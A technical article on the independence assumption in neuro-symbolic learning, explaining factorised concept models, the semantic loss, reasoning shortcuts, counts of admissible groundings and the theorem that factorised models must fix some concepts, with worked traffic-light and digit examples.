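# The independence assumption in neuro-symbolic learning and its bias toward deterministic concept groundings

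## Learning concepts from labels and rules, and why they were made independent (2018 to 2022)

Neuro-symbolic learning is a branch of machine learning that combines neural networks with explicit logical rules. The network handles the part of a task that nobody can write down as rules, such as recognising a handwritten digit or a pedestrian in a photograph. It predicts concepts, which are a small set of named, discrete properties such as "the first digit is a 4" or "the red light is on". Rules that people can write down, such as those of arithmetic or traffic law, then derive an answer from these concepts.

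Most of these systems treat the concepts as statistically independent given the input, so they compute the probability of a combination of concepts by multiplying the probabilities of the individual concepts. This independence assumption keeps the models small and the computations simple, and it spread with the first widely used systems between 2018 and 2022. It also limits the kinds of uncertainty a model can express, and since 2024 researchers have disagreed about how much this matters in practice.

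### How a neuro-symbolic predictor works

*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026), an overview of the field, describes the usual design as a neural network that extracts concepts (the concept extractor) followed by a reasoning procedure that applies the rules (the inference layer). For example, in a task from *DeepProbLog* (Manhaeve, Dumančić and colleagues, 2018), the input is a pair of handwritten digit images from the standard MNIST collection, and the label is the sum of the two digits.

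The network takes each image and outputs ten probabilities, one for each digit. The system uses these to compute a probability for every concept vector, which is one assignment of values to all the concepts. Here the concept vectors are the 100 possible pairs of digits, such as (3, 5). A fixed program, in this case addition, computes each pair's label. The system then adds up the probabilities of all the pairs with the same label. For example, the probability of the label 1 is the probability of (0, 1) plus that of (1, 0).

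In general, write x for the input, c for a concept vector, β for the program and y for the label. Then

p(y | x) = Σ p(c | x), summed over all concept vectors c with β(c) = y.

Training uses only pairs of x and y, so each example includes the sum of the two digits but not the digits themselves. Developers leave out concept annotations because they are expensive. They train the network to minimise −log p(y | x), which maximises the probability of the observed labels. Every step of the calculation is differentiable, so the gradient of this loss can be passed back through the program to the network.

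*NeurASP* (Yang, Ishay and Lee, 2023) derives the gradient that gives the network this feedback. Each concept vector consistent with the observed label raises the probabilities of the values it contains and lowers those of the alternatives. The effect on each value is stronger the more probable the rest of the vector already is. In digit addition with the label 1, the pair (0, 1) raises the probability that the first digit is 0, while the pair (1, 0) raises the probability that it is 1, so the network receives both corrections at once. It needs other examples to determine which is right, and in digit addition these are usually enough. Manhaeve and colleagues' network learned to classify digits from sums alone, and their system then added numbers of several digits without further training.

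### The semantic loss

*A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) introduced a closely related method for a different problem, in which a network has several yes-or-no outputs and a logical formula defines which combinations of them are legal. For example, the outputs might mark edges of a grid, and the formula might require the marked edges to form a path. The semantic loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the outputs satisfy the formula.

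Both methods can be described in terms of a constraint, a logical condition that the concept vector must satisfy. "The digits add up to 9" is a constraint just as "the edges form a path" is, except that it changes with each example's label. Minimising −log p(y | x) is therefore the same as minimising the semantic loss of the constraint that the concepts yield y. The sum inside the logarithm is called the weighted model count, because logicians call an assignment that satisfies a formula a model of it. The sum counts each satisfying concept vector, weighted by its probability.

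At prediction time, DeepProbLog still runs the program on new inputs, whereas a network trained with the semantic loss can answer without it and may break the rules on an unfamiliar input. This difference matters little for the concepts the network learns, since Marconato and colleagues report that both methods, when trained to the optimum, produce concept extractors that comply with the rules.

In an early experiment on predicting shortest paths in a 4-by-4 grid, with 1,600 examples, Xu and colleagues found that adding the semantic loss raised the share of predictions that formed a valid path from 7 to 70 per cent. The share that got the whole path right rose from 6 to 29 per cent. The training data contained the correct value of every output, so the constraint only supplemented ordinary supervision, whereas in digit addition the constraint is the only supervision the concepts get.

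### The independence assumption

Nothing so far says how the network's outputs become a probability for a whole concept vector. The independence assumption fills that gap. For n concepts c₁ to cₙ it sets

p(c | x) = p(c₁ | x) × p(c₂ | x) × … × p(cₙ | x).

A model of this form is a factorised model. A joint model, by contrast, can give the concepts dependent probabilities for the same input.

With n binary concepts there are 2ⁿ concept vectors, and an unrestricted distribution over them takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers, because the last probability follows from the rest. A factorised model, which treats the concepts as independent, needs only n. For twenty concepts, that is 20 numbers instead of 1,048,575. Independence also reduces the count for concepts with more than two values. In digit addition, each digit has exactly one of ten values, so independence is assumed only between the two digits, and the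 count falls from 99 free numbers to 18.

The assumption is that concepts are independent given each input, not across the dataset as a whole. Suppose half of a set of photographs show a red traffic light and the other half a green one. Across the set, the two concepts are completely dependent, since a red light is never green. A factorised model can still reproduce this by outputting "red on, green off" with certainty for the first half and the reverse for the second. Averaged over the photographs, it gives red and green a probability of 1/2 each and both together 0, whereas independence across the dataset would require 1/4 for both together. Correlations between concepts in the data are therefore not in themselves an objection to the assumption, which restricts the model only when two or more concepts are uncertain for the same image.

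### Why the early systems adopted it

van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2024), in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning*, give three general reasons for the assumption: faster inference, fewer parameters to train and easier implementation. The individual systems also came to it by routes of their own.

The semantic loss takes independence as an axiom. Xu and colleagues derive the loss from a list of requirements, such as that a stricter constraint can never lower it, and prove that only one function meets them all, up to a constant factor. One requirement ties the loss of a single concept vector to the probability of drawing that vector when each variable is sampled independently. They had no obvious alternative, because an ordinary network outputs one probability per variable. These probabilities do not determine a joint distribution, and multiplying them is the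 simplest way to get one.

DeepProbLog inherited the assumption from ProbLog, an older programming language for probabilistic logic. A ProbLog program consists of facts with probabilities and rules without them, and each fact is an independent random variable. In an example from Manhaeve and colleagues, a burglary has probability 0.1 and an earthquake 0.2, while Mary hears the alarm with probability 0.5 and John with probability 0.4. Because the facts are independent, the probability that there is a burglary and Mary hears the alarm, but there is no earthquake and John does not hear the alarm, is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.024. DeepProbLog lets a neural network supply some of these probabilities and keeps ProbLog's semantics and inference procedure almost unchanged.

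In ProbLog, assuming independent facts is less restrictive than it sounds, because the rules create dependence. For example, whether Mary calls and whether John calls are dependent events, since both follow from the same alarm. A programmer can also make two concepts dependent by adding a fact that influences both. Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, but note that hardly anyone does it in practice, because the shared benchmarks come with fixed programs and the network's outputs enter those programs directly as independent facts.

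NeurASP, introduced in 2020, applies DeepProbLog's idea to answer set programming, a logic language suited to search problems such as Sudoku. It also multiplies the probabilities of the network's outputs. If the rules allow several complete solutions for the same outputs, it divides the product equally among them. It finds the solutions by listing them one by one. This was faster than DeepProbLog's method on digit addition, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that it does not scale well.

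Scallop was designed to scale. Its first version dates from 2021, and *Scallop* (Li, Huang and Naik, 2023) describes the mature language. It attaches a tag, such as a probability, to every fact and propagates the tags through the rules. When a rule aggregates over n uncertain facts, for instance by counting them, there are 2ⁿ combinations of true and false to consider, so Scallop offers approximations. By default, it keeps only the most probable proof of each conclusion. The approach improved speed and data efficiency. In a simplified Pac-Man maze, a Scallop agent won 99.4 per cent of its test games after 50 training games, against 84.9 per cent for a purely neural agent after 50,000. Games won measure the final answer, and only indirectly whether the network recognises ghosts.

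### What independence does not make easy

Exact weighted model counting is #P-hard even for factorised models, which treat concepts as independent. If each of n binary concepts has probability 1/2, every concept vector has probability 1/2ⁿ, and the probability that a logical formula holds is the number of satisfying vectors divided by 2ⁿ. A fast method for computing that probability would therefore also count the solutions of any formula, which is the standard example of a #P-complete problem. The class #P contains the counting versions of problems whose solutions are easy to check, and computer scientists believe that its hardest problems have no efficient algorithm.

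Independence makes it convenient to exploit constraints that happen to have a good structure. DeepProbLog and the semantic loss both compile the constraint into a circuit of AND and OR gates in which the inputs of an AND gate never share a variable and the inputs of an OR gate are never true together. One can then replace each AND with a multiplication and each OR with an addition, and compute the probability of the constraint from the concept probabilities. The multiplications are correct because the concepts are independent. A single pass takes time proportional to the size of the circuit, and another pass in the opposite direction gives the gradients. For the constraint that exactly one of n outputs is true, this reduces the computation from the order of n² steps to the order of n, as Xu and colleagues note. For some other constraints, compilation is itself intractable.

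Independence is also not necessary for a tractable sum, and the case for factorised models was always one of convenience. In their 2025 paper, van Krieken and colleagues point to work from 2021 and 2022 that computes the same quantity efficiently without assuming independence.

### A traffic light and two digits

The first of two small examples that recur throughout the debate comes from van Krieken and colleagues in 2024. A network predicts whether the red and green lights are on in an image of a traffic light, under the constraint that they cannot both be on. This leaves three of the four concept vectors: only red on, only green on, or neither. The constraint does not favor any of these three.

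Suppose a factorised model gives red the probability 0.8 and green 0.75. The three permitted vectors then have these probabilities:

- only red on: 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20
- only green on: 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15
- neither on: 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05

These probabilities sum to 0.40, so the semantic loss is −ln 0.40, or about 0.92. Subtracting the forbidden vector's probability from 1 gives the same sum, 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.40. The loss is zero only when at least one of the two lights has probability 0.

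The second example, from the 2025 paper, uses a label. The input consists of two MNIST images, each of a 0 or a 1, and the label is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are the same. Logicians call this function XOR, for "exclusive or". Write p₁ and p₂ for the probabilities that the first and second image show a 1. Two concept vectors yield the label 1, and a factorised model gives that label the probability

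p₁ × (1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁) × p₂.

Suppose the images show a 0 and a 1, in that order, and a partly trained network outputs p₁ = 0.2 and p₂ = 0.7, which favor the correct digit for both images. The correct vector (0, 1) has probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, and the vector (1, 0) has probability 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06. The label 1 therefore has probability 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62, and the loss is −ln 0.62, about 0.48.

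### Why the assumption looks harmless

In most benchmark tasks, a person can identify every concept from the image, and the concepts determine the label. Van Krieken and colleagues formalised these two conditions in 2025. When both hold, the correct distribution for each image gives probability 1 to a single concept vector. Such a distribution is always a product of one factor per concept, with each factor equal to 0 or 1. A factorised model can therefore represent it exactly, and there seems to be no reason to use a more complicated model.

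The first condition fails when part of the scene is hidden. If a lorry blocks a self-driving car's view of a traffic light that must be either red or green, the correct answer is a distribution in which red and green depend on each other, and no factorised model can represent it.

Even when the images are clear, a model that can represent the correct concepts may learn different ones. If the earlier XOR network swaps 0 and 1, it outputs p₁ = 0.8 and p₂ = 0.3 for the same two images and so favors the wrong digit for both. The label 1 still has probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62, and the loss is still 0.48. The same holds for pairs of equal digits, because the formula for the label 0, p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂), also keeps its value when each probability is replaced by its complement. The swapped network therefore has the same loss as the original on every training example, and adding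 more images of the same kind would not change this.

A grounding maps the true concept vectors to the ones the model predicts. The correct grounding leaves each vector unchanged. In the XOR task, swapping 0 and 1 sends (0, 1) to (1, 0) and (0, 0) to (1, 1). This grounding still yields the right label on all the training data, so it is admissible. An admissible grounding that differs from the correct one is a reasoning shortcut. When van Krieken and colleagues trained a factorised model on the XOR task twenty times, all twenty runs learned to predict the labels, but eleven had learned 0 as 1 and 1 as 0.

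Such an exchange causes no errors as long as the program stays the same. Marconato and colleagues describe a car that must stop for a pedestrian or a red light. A network that classifies pedestrians as red lights still makes every stopping decision correctly, since either concept alone is enough. The developers then reuse the network with a new rule that lets the car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians on the street. In an emergency with a person in the road, the network outputs a red light and no pedestrian, so the car drives on.

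## What a count of deterministic groundings proves (2023 to 2026)

In the XOR task, swapping 0 and 1 leaves every label unchanged, and anyone who knows the program can work this out without training a network. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) generalised this into a test that counts a task's admissible groundings. If only the correct grounding is admissible, a network that fits the training labels perfectly must have learned the correct concepts.

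The test counts only deterministic groundings, which map each true concept vector to exactly one predicted vector. A neural network outputs probabilities, which it can spread over concept vectors in infinitely many ways. Marconato and colleagues showed that, under two assumptions, the deterministic groundings still determine all the other solutions.

### The assumptions and the count

They assume that the image determines the concepts and that the concepts determine the label, the same two conditions under which the independence assumption looks harmless. They model an image as the output of an invertible function of the true concept vector g and of style, such as handwriting, which has no effect on the label. Because the function is invertible, different concept vectors never produce the same image. The label is β(g), where β is the program.

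A deterministic grounding α is admissible if

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every true concept vector g in the training data.

The count is the number of functions α that meet this condition. It is at least one, because the correct grounding always does.

The condition does not mention images, though a network may respond differently to different images of the same g. Averaging its outputs over those images gives p(c | g), the probability that it predicts c when the truth is g. Under the two assumptions, an optimal network gives the right label probability 1 on every image. An average of probabilities is 1 only if each of them is 1, ignoring images that never occur. A network is therefore optimal on the images exactly when its averaged version is optimal on the concept vectors.

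### Why every optimum is an average of groundings

Suppose that for each true vector g, someone draws one predicted vector at random from p(c | g), independently of the draws for the other true vectors. Together the draws form a function α from true to predicted vectors, which comes up with probability

w(α) = Π p(α(g) | g), multiplied over all g.

Among functions drawn in this way, the share that send g to c is p(c | g). The network's output is thus a weighted average of functions:

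p(c | g) = Σ w(α), summed over all α with α(g) = c.

This holds for any network, trained or not. An optimal network gives probability 0 to every concept vector with the wrong label, so a drawn function g never maps an input to such a vector. Every function with positive weight is therefore admissible, and the optimal concept distribution is a weighted average of admissible groundings.

Conversely, if two concept distributions both assign probability 1 to the right label, any weighted average of them does too, because the probability of a label is a sum of probabilities of concept vectors. The optimal distributions therefore form a polytope, the many-dimensional version of a polygon, and the admissible groundings are its corners.

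### Counting the groundings of XOR

In the two-digit XOR task, each label fits two of the four concept vectors. An admissible grounding can map each vector to either of the two with the same label, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 admissible groundings. They include the correct grounding, the one that swaps 0 and 1, and groundings that merge vectors, for instance by mapping both (0, 1) and (1, 0) to (0, 1).

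If n concept vectors share a label, an admissible grounding can map each of them to any of the n, which gives nⁿ possibilities. If the training data contain every concept vector, the number of admissible groundings is the product of these values over all labels. This is 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 for XOR with three digits and more than 10⁷⁸ for the addition of two digits from 0 to 9.

These numbers apply to a network that processes all the images together. Developers often apply one digit classifier to each image separately. A grounding is then a single function from digits to digits, used in every position. For the digits 0 and 1 there are four such functions. Reading every image as a 0, or every image as a 1, makes all pairs look equal, which gives the wrong label for pairs whose XOR is 1. Reading the digits correctly and swapping 0 and 1 both give the right labels, so the count for two-digit XOR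 falls from 16 to 2.

For three digits, the count of deterministic groundings falls from 65,536 to 1, because exchanging 0 and 1 in all three places changes the label. The count also falls to 1 for addition. The sum of two equal digits is twice the digit, so these pairs alone determine which digit the classifier must assign to each image.

Marconato and colleagues tested these predictions with DeepProbLog, the semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks, a system based on degrees of truth. They collected 30 nearly optimal runs of each on training data that contained every combination of concepts. On three-digit XOR, where the networks received the true digits instead of images, every run without a shared classifier learned a shortcut. On digit addition, 83 to 100 per cent of the runs without one did, depending on the system. No run with a shared classifier learned a shortcut on either task.

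### What a count of one settles

If the correct grounding is the only admissible one, the polytope is a single point, and every optimal network assigns probability 1 to the correct concept vector. This holds for both joint and factorised models, because the solution is unique and a factorised model can represent it.

However, the count must cover every grounding that the model can produce. If the network is unrestricted, the count is one only when each label fits a single concept vector, so the label already determines the concepts. In other tasks, a count of one depends on an added restriction, such as the shared classifier. A joint model that reads all the images at once does not have this restriction, and its count for three-digit XOR is 65,536 again. Its design has to preserve the restriction to keep the count at one, for example by choosing among several digit classifiers at random and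 applying the chosen one to every image.

Training on two tasks with the same concepts can also lower the count. Marconato and colleagues used only the digit pairs (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). The sums of these pairs allow two groundings, the correct one and one that maps 0, 1, 2 and 3 to 1, 0, 1 and 4. The products allow more, because 2 is multiplied only by 0, so its value never affects the result. Only the correct grounding fits both the sums and the products.

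The F1 score for concepts combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 100. DeepProbLog scored 0 when it learned from sums alone, 38 from products alone and 99.8 from both. With sums alone, its label score was also low, at 68, so training had not reached an optimum.

### What a factorised model can reach when the count is higher

In the unrestricted XOR task, when the true pair is (0, 1), a joint model can divide its probability between (0, 1) and (1, 0) in any proportion. It has one such free proportion for each of the four true pairs, so the polytope is a four-dimensional cube whose corners are the 16 admissible groundings.

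A factorised model must also assign zero probability to the two vectors with the wrong label, (0, 0) and (1, 1). Their probabilities are (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) and p₁p₂, where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the first and second digit are 1. Both products are zero only if one of p₁ and p₂ is 1 and the other is 0. The same reasoning applies to pairs of equal digits. If the model responds the same way to all images of a pair, it can therefore reach only the corners of the cube.

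In the averaging argument, a factorised model effectively draws a grounding for each digit separately. If it divides its weight between the correct grounding and the exchange, some draws apply the correct grounding to one digit and the exchange to the other, which produces the wrong label. When both groundings have weight 1/2, this happens half the time, and the loss is −ln(1/2), or about 0.69. A joint model with the same weights can draw one grounding for both digits, which gives a loss of 0.

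Other constraints allow a factorised model more zero-loss distributions. If the car must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, the label "stop" fits three concept vectors: only a pedestrian, only a red light, or both. A joint model can represent every distribution over these three vectors, which together form a triangle with the vectors as its corners. A factorised model has zero loss when either concept has probability 1, whatever the probability of the other, and these distributions form two sides of the triangle. It cannot represent uncertainty between only a pedestrian and only a red light, which is the third side. Van Krieken and colleagues generalised this pattern in 2024 using implicants, the partial assignments that guarantee a constraint is satisfied.

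Marconato and colleagues had already noted in an appendix that, for DeepProbLog and the semantic loss, a weighted average of solutions is itself a solution only if it factorises for every input. They added that systems without the independence assumption could express any weighted average.

The words "for every input" matter because a factorised network that reads both images together could apply the correct grounding to pairs in dark ink and the exchange to pairs in light ink. Its output, averaged over all images, would then lie between the two groundings, even though the network would be completely certain about each image.

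Fuzzy logic has the same restriction. Logic Tensor Networks give the statement "A or B" the degree of truth a + b − ab, where a and b are the degrees of A and B. This is also the formula for the probability of "A or B" when A and B are independent, so it penalises uncertainty between "only A" and "only B" in the same way. If a network gives the two equal weight, both degrees are 1/2, and the statement gets 3/4 instead of 1. Marconato and colleagues used this case to show that averages of optimal solutions need not be optimal for such systems.

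### Which optimum training finds

Every point of the polytope has the same loss, so the labels don't favour one point over another. The count also doesn't give the probability of each training outcome. Training could always find the correct grounding even with a count of two, although van Krieken and colleagues' factorised XOR models split between the two.

For a joint model, the polytope includes distributions that put all their probability on one grounding and others that spread it evenly across several. The count does not determine which of these the model will learn. Shortcut awareness, the ability to spread probability across several groundings while still predicting the label, needs a separate analysis, which van Krieken and colleagues provided in 2025.

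Marconato and colleagues (2023) tested digit addition on only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. If a shared classifier reads every 8 as some digit t, the sums force it to read 0, 2, 4 and 6 as 8 − t, 10 − t, 12 − t and t − 2. All of these are valid digits only when t is between 3 and 8, so the even digits allow six groundings. The odd digits also allow six, which makes 36 in total. Marconato and colleagues reported 49, but a computer search by Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, also found 36, the correct grounding and 35 shortcuts. The count covers only optimal groundings, and training can fail to reach an optimum at all.

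Annotating the digits 4 and 9 removes all 35 shortcuts, which reduces the count to one. Even with these annotations, DeepProbLog's concept score was only 0.1 out of 100, and its label score of 85 shows that it had not reached an optimum. Adding a loss term that rewards the network for using all the digits equally often raised the concept score to 88. A further penalty for failing to reconstruct the images from the concepts raised it to 96. Because the count was already one, these gains came from making the correct solution easier to find.

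### When the image leaves the concepts open

When something hides part of the scene, as when a lorry blocks a traffic light, no factorised model can represent the correct distribution. For example, suppose a camera shows that exactly one of two lamps, red or green, is on, but glare hides which, and both cases are equally likely. The correct distribution gives probability 1/2 to "only red" and 1/2 to "only green", so it is neither deterministic nor factorised.

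If a factorised model gives red probability p and green probability 1 − p, then "only red" has probability p² and "only green" has probability (1 − p)². The table shows two losses for different values of p. The semantic loss is for the constraint that exactly one lamp is on. The concept loss is the average negative log-probability the model gives to the true concept vector.

| Model | Probability that exactly one lamp is on | Semantic loss | Concept loss |
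|---|---|---|---|
| Factorised, p = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 1.39 |
| Factorised, p = 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 2.41 |
| Factorised, p = 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.62 |
| Factorised, p = 1 | 1 | 0 | infinite |
| Joint, evenly divided | 1 | 0 | 0.69 |

If the constraint is the only supervision, minimising the semantic loss pushes p towards 0 or 1. The factorised model then puts nearly all its probability on one lamp being on, without any evidence, and is wrong half the time. The joint model satisfies the constraint without ruling out either lamp.

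The result is different if the label reveals which lamp is on. For example, the driver may stop at red and drive on at green, with the program giving "stop" only for the vector "only red" and "go" only for "only green". Training then minimises the concept loss, and the best factorised model has p = 0.5. This model gives each lamp the correct probability, but it assigns half of its total probability to "both on" and "neither on", which are impossible.

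This model's loss is 1.39, compared with 0.69 for the joint model, which is the lowest possible because the image does not show which lamp is on. The difference is ln 2, or one bit per image. It equals the mutual information between the lamps, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. In general, replacing a joint distribution with the product of its individual probabilities raises the loss by the mutual information.

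In this second version, each label fits only one concept vector, so the count of admissible groundings is one. The proof that joint and factorised models are equivalent when the count is one therefore depends on the images being clear.

### When the concepts leave the label open

The other assumption can also fail. Suppose a traffic light is red, amber or green, and drivers always stop at red, always go at green, and stop at amber half the time. If the program uses these same probabilities, a deterministic grounding that fits the labels must classify each colour correctly, so the count is again one.

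A count of deterministic groundings can miss some optimal solutions. Suppose the data label amber lights "stop" half the time. A network could read every amber light as red with probability 1/2 and green with probability 1/2, and so match the data without recognising amber. The count excludes this solution because always reading amber as red, or always as green, would not be optimal. Marconato and colleagues prove that such solutions can exist when the concepts do not determine the label, and that in some tasks they may be the only optima. A factorised model can also learn the solution in this example, since the colour is a single concept.

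### When the model also learns the rules

The 2023 count applies to systems whose developers supply the program that maps concepts to labels. Other concept-based models learn this mapping along with the concepts. In 2025, Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues extended the count to these models in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*. They count pairs of functions, one from true to predicted concept vectors and one from concept vectors to labels.

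Learned concepts have no names, so the definition ignores differences that come only from reordering the concepts or renaming their values, as long as the learned rules change to match. A pair of learned concepts and rules that fits the labels but differs from the correct pair in any other way is a joint reasoning shortcut. For example, a model trained to predict whether the sum of two digits is odd might recognise only whether each digit is odd, and then check whether the two answers differ.

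Bortolotti and colleagues prove that if a task has no deterministic joint shortcuts, every optimal model has the correct concepts and rules up to renaming, even if it could have spread its probability over several concept vectors. The theorem needs the same two assumptions as before and a condition on the inference layer called extremality. Under this condition, uncertainty between concept vectors with different predicted labels must reduce the layer's certainty about the label. Precisely, for every mixture of two such vectors, the probability of the most likely label must be lower than it is for at least one of the vectors alone.

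DeepProbLog and the semantic loss meet this condition because they sum the probabilities of concept vectors. If a vector that means "stop" has probability 0.6 and one that means "go" has 0.4, the label "stop" gets probability 0.6. A layer that rounded this to 1 would violate the condition, since a model could then predict every label with probability 1 without assigning probability 1 to any single concept vector. The condition applies only to the inference layer, so both joint and factorised models can meet it.

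The published proof does not cover the whole theorem. It considers only mixtures of two deterministic groundings, and extremality restricts only mixtures of two concept vectors. A layer could satisfy extremality and still assign a label with certainty to some mixture of three vectors. This gap does not affect layers that add up probabilities, because the averaging argument covers any number of groundings.

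A further problem arises when renaming the values leaves the rules unchanged. Bortolotti and colleagues state the theorem for unrestricted groundings, but most of their experiments process digits or objects separately. With one shared digit classifier, exchanging 0 and 1 in the XOR task is only a renaming, so the task has no deterministic joint shortcuts. Yet a joint model that gives the two readings equal weight is also optimal, and it does not use either set of names consistently. To rule out such mixtures, a proof for shared classifiers must also require that every renaming changes the rules, which is true of digit addition but not of XOR.

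Their experiments on digit addition, which has no joint shortcuts when one classifier reads both digits, partly support the theorem. One network that learned both its concepts and its rules reached a concept score of 99 out of 100 when its loss included a small term that encouraged varied concepts. Without that term, its concept score was 74, although its label score was 98 in both cases.

When predicting whether the sum is odd, a task with many joint shortcuts, the models tended to merge concepts. Deep Symbolic Learning, a system that learns concepts and rules together, scored 94 on labels and 7 on concepts, using only two of the ten digit values. Bortolotti and colleagues attribute such results to simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions. This explanation gives some indication of which shortcuts are likely.

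### Checking a task by computer

Takemura and colleagues treat the search for shortcuts as a constraint satisfaction problem, in which a solver looks for values that meet a list of conditions. They give the solver the rules and the correct grounding, and it searches for a different grounding that also satisfies the rules. If it finds one, their repair procedure constrains one of the values on which the two groundings differ to be correct, then searches again. Each step removes at least one shortcut, so a task with k shortcuts needs at most k additional constraints.

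They count only deterministic groundings and cite Bortolotti and colleagues for the relation to general optima. For systems that add up probabilities, the 2023 averaging argument already establishes this relation if the two assumptions hold.

Most of the theory by Takemura and colleagues also assumes that the grounding is one-to-one, meaning that no two digits get the same reading. This assumption can hide shortcuts that a network could learn. In one benchmark, the digits run from 0 to 4 and the training sums are 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. The correct grounding is the only one-to-one solution. But a classifier that reads 0 and 1 correctly could also read 2, 3 and 4 as 3, 2 and 3, or as 4, 1 and 2, and still get every sum right. Takemura and colleagues count the solutions both with and without the one-to-one assumption, but only the count without it justifies a conclusion about an ordinary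 network.

Checking whether two values can be swapped is also not enough. Suppose three concepts each take one of the values 0, 1 and 2, and each concept after the first must be one more than the previous one, with 0 following 2. The solutions are (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). Swapping any two values breaks the rule, but shifting all three by one does not. A joint model could give each solution probability 1/3. A factorised model that always satisfies the rule would have to give one solution probability 1, because the value of any concept determines the other two.

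Takemura and colleagues prove that deciding whether a grounding is unique is coNP-complete. A second grounding is easy to check once found, but computer scientists believe that no efficient method can rule one out in every case. The solver took less than a second on small benchmarks, but for two driving tasks with 21 concepts it reached its limit of 10,000 groundings, even when the groundings had to be one-to-one. The researchers described these tasks with only a few artificial examples. A full training set would impose more constraints and might leave fewer groundings.

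## The theorem that factorised models must fix some concepts (2024)

Under the rule that a traffic light must never show red and green together, a factorised model that gives the two lights probabilities p(r) and p(g) of being on has the semantic loss

L = −log(1 − p(r) p(g)).

This is zero only if the model is certain that a particular light is off, although the rule contains no evidence about which one.

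In 2024, van Krieken and colleagues proved that every constraint that forbids anything forces factorised models to fix some concepts, and that the constraint's logical form determines which concepts a model can fix. Their theorems describe all the concept distributions that have zero loss for a single input, whatever network produces them.

### How training fixes a light

A network computes each probability from an unbounded score z through the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and gradient descent adjusts the scores. The derivative of the loss with respect to the score for red is

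p(r) p(g) (1 − p(r)) / (1 − p(r) p(g)).

This is always positive, so every step lowers the score for red, and the same holds for green. The formula for green has 1 − p(g) in place of 1 − p(r), so the score of the less probable light falls faster. If p(r) is 0.8 and p(g) is 0.75, the derivatives are 0.30 for red and 0.375 for green. Once either probability is close to 0, so is their product, and both derivatives almost vanish.

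The result of this process depends on the starting scores. If the probabilities start at 0.95 for red and 0.74 for green, 10,000 steps with a learning rate of 0.1 change them to about 0.90 and 0.001. The model then gives green almost no chance of being on, while its probability for red has barely changed. If they start at 0.875 and 0.80, the same training ends at about 0.13 and 0.005, which is close to certainty that both lights are off. The calculation uses no images, so the loss and the starting point alone produce the deterministic bias, the tendency of training to give some concepts probability 0 or 1 without evidence for that choice.

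### Implicants and covers

Van Krieken and colleagues use terms from logic to state the general result. A partial assignment gives values to some of the concepts and leaves the others open. Its cover is the set of concept vectors that agree with it. For example, the partial assignment "red off" covers two vectors, one with green on and one with green off.

A partial assignment is an implicant of a constraint if the constraint permits every vector in its cover. "Red off" is an implicant of the traffic-light rule because the rule holds whatever the green light does, but "red on" is not, because its cover includes the vector in which both lights are on. The rule has five implicants: "red off", "green off" and the three permitted vectors, which assign a value to both lights.

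An implicant is prime if removing any one of its values destroys the guarantee. "Red off" and "green off" are each prime. "Red off and green off" is an implicant but not prime, since either value is enough on its own. The philosopher W. V. Quine studied prime implicants in the 1950s to simplify logical formulas, and the standard procedure for finding them is the Quine–McCluskey algorithm.

### The theorem and its proof

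Call a concept fixed if the model gives it probability 0 or 1, and open if its probability lies strictly in between. The theorem is then:

A factorised distribution satisfies a constraint with probability 1 if and only if the values of its fixed concepts form an implicant of that constraint.

The proof depends on which concept vectors have positive probability. A factorised model computes a vector's probability as a product with one factor per concept, so the probability is positive exactly when every factor is. The factor for a fixed concept is 1 if the vector agrees with the fixed value and 0 if it does not. The factor for an open concept is positive whichever value the concept takes. The vectors with positive probability are therefore exactly those that agree with all the fixed values, and together they form the cover of those values.

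The model satisfies the constraint with certainty when it gives zero probability to every forbidden vector. This happens exactly when the cover contains no forbidden vectors, which is the definition of an implicant, so the proof is complete in both directions.

The argument uses independence only to show that a factorised model must give positive probability to every combination of values its open concepts can take. A joint model can leave both lights open and still give zero probability to only the combination in which both are on.

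If a model fixes no concepts, its cover contains all 2ⁿ concept vectors. A constraint that forbids any of these vectors therefore forces the model to fix at least one concept. More generally, a model that fixes k of n concepts has a cover of 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ vectors, and the constraint must permit all of them. If the constraint permits m vectors, k is therefore at least n − log₂ m.

This is only a lower bound, and many constraints require more fixed concepts. With 20 lamps, the rule "at least one lamp is on" excludes only one vector, and a factorised model can satisfy it by fixing a single lamp as on. The rule "exactly one lamp is on" permits 20 vectors, so the bound requires at least 16 fixed lamps, but the model must fix all 20. If it left any lamp open, it would give positive probability to two vectors that differ only in that lamp, and they cannot both have exactly one lamp on. A concept can stay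 open only if changing it alone turns some permitted vector into another permitted one.

The theorem assumes a probability of exactly 1, which a network trained by gradient descent approaches but never reaches, but its conclusion still holds approximately when the loss is small. If the two lights are on together with probability 0.01, the smaller of p(r) and p(g) is at most 0.1, because the product of two larger numbers would exceed 0.01. The requirement is tighter in the XOR task. The probability of the label 1 is a weighted average of p₂ and 1 − p₂, where p₂ is the probability that the second digit is a 1. If the label has probability 0.99, at least one of p₂ and 1 − p₂ must be 0.99 or more. The same argument applies to the first digit.

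Van Krieken and colleagues state the theorem for yes-or-no concepts, but the proof also works for concepts with more values. Each concept then has a set of values with positive probability in place of fixed values, and every combination drawn from these sets must be permitted.

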